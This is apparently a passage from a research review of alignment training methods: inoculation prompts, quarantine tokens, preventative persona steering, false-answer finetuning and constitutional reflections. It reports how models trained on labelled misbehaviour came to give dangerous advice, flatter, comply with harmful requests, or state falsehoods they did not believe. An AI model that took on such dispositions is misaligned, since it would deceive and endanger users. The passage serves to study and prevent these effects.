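O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward some midtrained models for giving dangerous advice in quarantine mode, then tested them with a system prompt stating that the assistant was *not* in that mode. Of the models from three training runs, one misbehaved on both sets of test questions, another still gave dangerous advice but misbehaved less on general questions, and the third misbehaved at a moderate rate on both. None followed the negation and behaved well throughout, so the token's presence seems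 to have mattered more than the "not" before it.

### Demonstrating and describing misbehaviour

O'Brien and colleagues compared documents that quote a misbehaving AI with documents that only describe what it does. Training on either kind brought misalignment well below the control, but the documents with quotations reduced it more. Negation neglect might have led one to expect the reverse, since quotations give the model something to imitate. However, the documents with quotations totalled about 262 million tokens, and those without totalled only 140 million. Both models trained on 300 million tokens, so the descriptive documents must have repeated about twice, and the lack of variety may have made them less effective.

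After midtraining but before the finetuning on dangerous advice, the model gave no dangerous advice and misbehaved on only 2% of the broader tests. The quoted misbehaviour, which the documents restricted to one mode, had apparently not spread outside it. This seems to conflict with the result on forbidden examples, but differences between the set-ups may explain this. The documents describe AI systems from the outside, whereas finetuning on misbehaviour usually trains the model to produce it as its own reply. Training on the 200,000 ordinary conversations may also have removed any tendency to misbehave left by midtraining.

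More documents did not always help. In a separate series of models, 10 million tokens had little effect, and 300 million gave the lowest rates, 26% on the advice questions and 19% on the broader tests. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rates rose again to 38% and 26%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest negation neglect as a possible factor, because every document both shows misbehaviour and restricts it to one mode, and in large numbers the examples may outweigh the restriction. They did not test this. Examining the 1.8-billion-token model before the last stage would be one test, since a model that had neglected the restriction should already misbehave by then. The results also depended on the choice of model. The method did not work consistently at 30 billion weights, and at 550 billion it clearly reduced only the broader misalignment.

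### Why one label might hold where another fails

If training changes a model less when the label already makes the behaviour likely, labelling flattery as requested should confine it better than labelling it as forbidden. Contrast in the training data may also help. The quarantine documents describe behaviour both inside and outside the mode, whereas a notice attached to every bad example provides no such contrast. But contrast can't be the whole explanation, because the control without midtraining was also trained on 200,000 normal conversations without the token and 18,000 harmful ones with its name in the prompt, and it still misbehaved without the name.

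Inoculation also has an easier standard to meet, because it succeeds if the model shows the behaviour only when the label is present, even if the label reliably brings it out. A notice that flattery is forbidden is supposed to stop flattery everywhere. If the tests of forbidden examples left the notice out, as the tests of false claims did, such notices fail even the easier standard, because the behaviour appeared without them.

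A label changes what an example implies about the character in it. According to Tan and colleagues, inoculation explains why finetuning on insecure code causes less emergent misalignment when the context is educational. An assistant that writes insecure code for a class is doing what it was asked to do. By the same logic, an assistant that flatters right after a notice forbidding flattery is disobedient as well as flattering. If the model generalises from the kind of character its training replies suggest, training with the notice could harm its character more than training without it. Testing this would require comparing the same examples under two labels, one requesting the behaviour and one forbidding it.

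### Adding the trait during training

*Preventative steering* works like an inoculation prompt but uses a vector. The method comes from *Persona Vectors*, the 2025 paper that introduced the usual way of extracting such vectors. A developer makes a vector v for the unwanted trait and adds αv to the activations at one layer throughout finetuning, while training adjusts the weights as usual. The developer then removes the vector before using the model.

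*Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that finetuning can in effect add a constant vector to a model's activations. If this vector lies along a persona direction, finetuning has the same effect as steering that never switches off. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a shift of d along v. If the developer supplies α, the weights only have to learn the remainder b:

b + α = d, so b = d − α.

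Suppose the flattering replies require a shift of 4. In ordinary finetuning, α is 0 and the weights learn all 4. With α = 3, they learn only 1, which is all that remains once the developer removes the vector. With α = 5, they learn −1, so the finished model should flatter less than it did before finetuning.

Subtracting the vector during training should therefore have the opposite effect to subtracting it while the finished model runs. With α = −3, the weights have to learn 7 to fit the same data, and the model ends up more flattering than it would without steering. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment with this outcome, in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment, though the result comes from a single experimental condition. Deleting the component along the direction, instead of subtracting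 a fixed amount, lowered misalignment. This fits the formula, because deletion also removes whatever the weights add along v up to that layer, so compensating would not improve the fit to the data.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method on sycophancy and hallucination. Finetuning on examples of these traits raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores after the same finetuning with the vector added at a coefficient of 3, the highest strength tested.

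| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Preventative steering helped, but all six models still showed far more of the trait than the originals, except perhaps Llama on sycophancy. The formula assumes that one vector captures everything the model learns about the trait from the data, but the weights can probably learn much of it in other directions or in later layers. Subtracting the vector while the model runs brought the scores below 6%, but Tang's team did this only on the original models, which had little of the trait to begin with. The results therefore don't show which method works better on the same model.

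Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering, with a coefficient of 5, to other methods in nine set-ups. Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting had the best trade-offs on average between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. One type of inoculation adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one, but the margins of error were wide.

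### What preventative steering costs

The inventors of preventative steering recommend it partly because it preserves a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. An online critic disputed this, reading the original results as showing that steering strong enough to cut the evil score from about 90 to 50 also cut MMLU from about 58% to 50%, which would be a substantial loss. Tang and colleagues found no comparable drop. For any one model and trait, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points across all steering strengths, and the replies stayed coherent. But they did not test evil, so their results can't refute the criticism about that trait.

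MMLU also doesn't measure changes in character. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, adding the hallucination vector during finetuning cut the compliance rate from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model and from 91% to 6% in the larger one. Hallucination fell much less. Tang and colleagues think the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that the vector mostly counteracted this.

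Some side effects were unwelcome. With the sycophancy vector, Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, though its compliance with unsafe requests in another test fell slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small changes like these may be noise. The large changes for hallucination are less likely to be noise, and they suggest that a vector for one trait can change how readily a model refuses requests even when its knowledge is intact.

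### Training a model to say what it does not believe

An instruction can affect a model's character even if it never appears in the training data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used two prompts to have a model write false answers about 12 well-known facts. The *instructed-false* prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, for example as if Remain had won the 2016 Brexit referendum, and never to admit that this was false. The *immersive-false* prompt described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. The researchers then finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on the questions and answers without the prompts.

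The instructed-false answers caused more misalignment. Models trained on them gave more misaligned replies to one set of unrelated questions for all 12 facts, and to a second set for 11 facts, with no difference for the twelfth. Villegas-Suarez's team attribute this to a conflict between what a model says and what it believes. They used a truth probe to measure how strongly each finetuned model still represented the true fact as true. Among the instructed-false models, this measure correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on the first set of questions and 0.77 on the second.

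That is a close relation for 12 facts, but a related experiment makes it harder to interpret. When the researchers finetuned models on wrong answers to maths problems, misaligned replies rose from 4% to over 60% as the answers became more wrong. But the probe also became worse at distinguishing those answers from the truth, and only the models' multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the correct answer. So the evidence of a conflict comes from the probe in the experiment on facts, and mainly from the multiple-choice questions in the maths experiment.

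The false answers may also carry traces of the instructions that produced them. A classifier based only on which words appeared in the answers could distinguish the instructed-false answers from the immersive-false ones. If a model told to mislead people writes slightly differently from one that accepts a false world, training on its answers could teach a deceptive speaker's style along with the false fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues regard the differences as surface wording, and content filters flagged almost nothing harmful in either set.

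If their explanation is right, a label that works only partly could be worse than one that fails. Suppose a label kept a model from believing a claim, but training still made the model repeat it. Among the 12 facts, repeating a claim without believing it went with the most misalignment. A model that neglected the label completely would believe the claim and might be less misaligned, though also less accurate. This is speculation, since none of the training data in these experiments contained a visible label.

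### Reflections added to harmful text

A developer can add the response that the model should have to harmful text, instead of labelling the text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, did this from the start of a model's training. They used a classifier to find the harmful documents among about 500 million. Another model then inserted a first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, into each harmful document and into an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of all documents. In each reflection, it judged the preceding text by a written list of values, called a *constitution*. The new model learned to predict both the documents and the reflections, so the harmful text remained in its training data.

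The researchers compared models with 3 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens and then given the same assistant training. Models trained on reflections from the start followed the constitution better than a model with ordinary training and a model that had learned nothing from the harmful documents. They also chose risky options less often in moral dilemmas and resisted more attempts to obtain harmful answers. Reflections that appeared only near the end of pretraining protected against such attempts at least as well but did not improve choices in the dilemmas.

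Unlike a notice, a reflection shows how the assistant should speak. The same special token comes before each reflection and before the assistant's replies in later conversations, so the model can learn to continue harmful text as harmful text but, after the token, to speak as the constitution asks. Like the corrections and in-context distillation that worked better than labels against false claims, reflections give the model something right to say. The benefits shrank, however, when the conversations that later trained the assistant did not fit the persona in the reflections.

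The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same documents with plain warnings such as "This text is harmful", so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the first-person voice and how much from having any comment at all. The harmful documents were also general training text, not examples of misbehaviour for the model to produce as its own replies, so the results may not carry over to finetuning on forbidden behaviour.

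### Movement along persona vectors

No study seems to have measured how far a model moves along persona vectors after training on behaviour labelled forbidden. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues came closest, but their training data had no such labels. They finetuned models on wrong answers in four subjects, then projected the models' replies to 50 neutral questions onto eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) increased most, and the increases were larger when the training answers were more wrong.

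The researchers also tried to use the vectors to predict misalignment before training. They ran the instructed-false and immersive-false answers through the original model and projected the activations onto the vectors. Both sets scored higher than true answers for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The two sets scored similarly to each other, even though training on the instructed-false answers caused more misalignment. A developer who screened training data this way would have detected the false answers but not the effect of the framing.

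O'Brien and colleagues measured the character of a model trained on labelled misbehaviour, though they used a multiple-choice personality test. With the quarantine token in the prompt, the scores for machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy rose almost to the top of the scale, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell. Without the token, the first three scores were low. This suggests that a label can control a whole set of traits, although the label here permitted misbehaviour instead of forbidding it.

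To test the effect of forbidding labels, researchers could finetune three copies of one model on the same flattering replies, one with no label, one with the label "This reply is forbidden", and one with the label "Flatter the user". They would finetune a fourth copy on candid replies. Each copy would then answer new requests with and without its label, and the researchers would project the replies onto a sycophancy vector and have a judge rate them for flattery. If a label confines the trait, both scores should rise only when the label is present. If the model neglects the label, they should rise in both cases. The researchers would first need to check that texts which mention flattery without flattering anyone don't score high on the vector, because a model trained on thousands of notices about flattery might also start to write about it.
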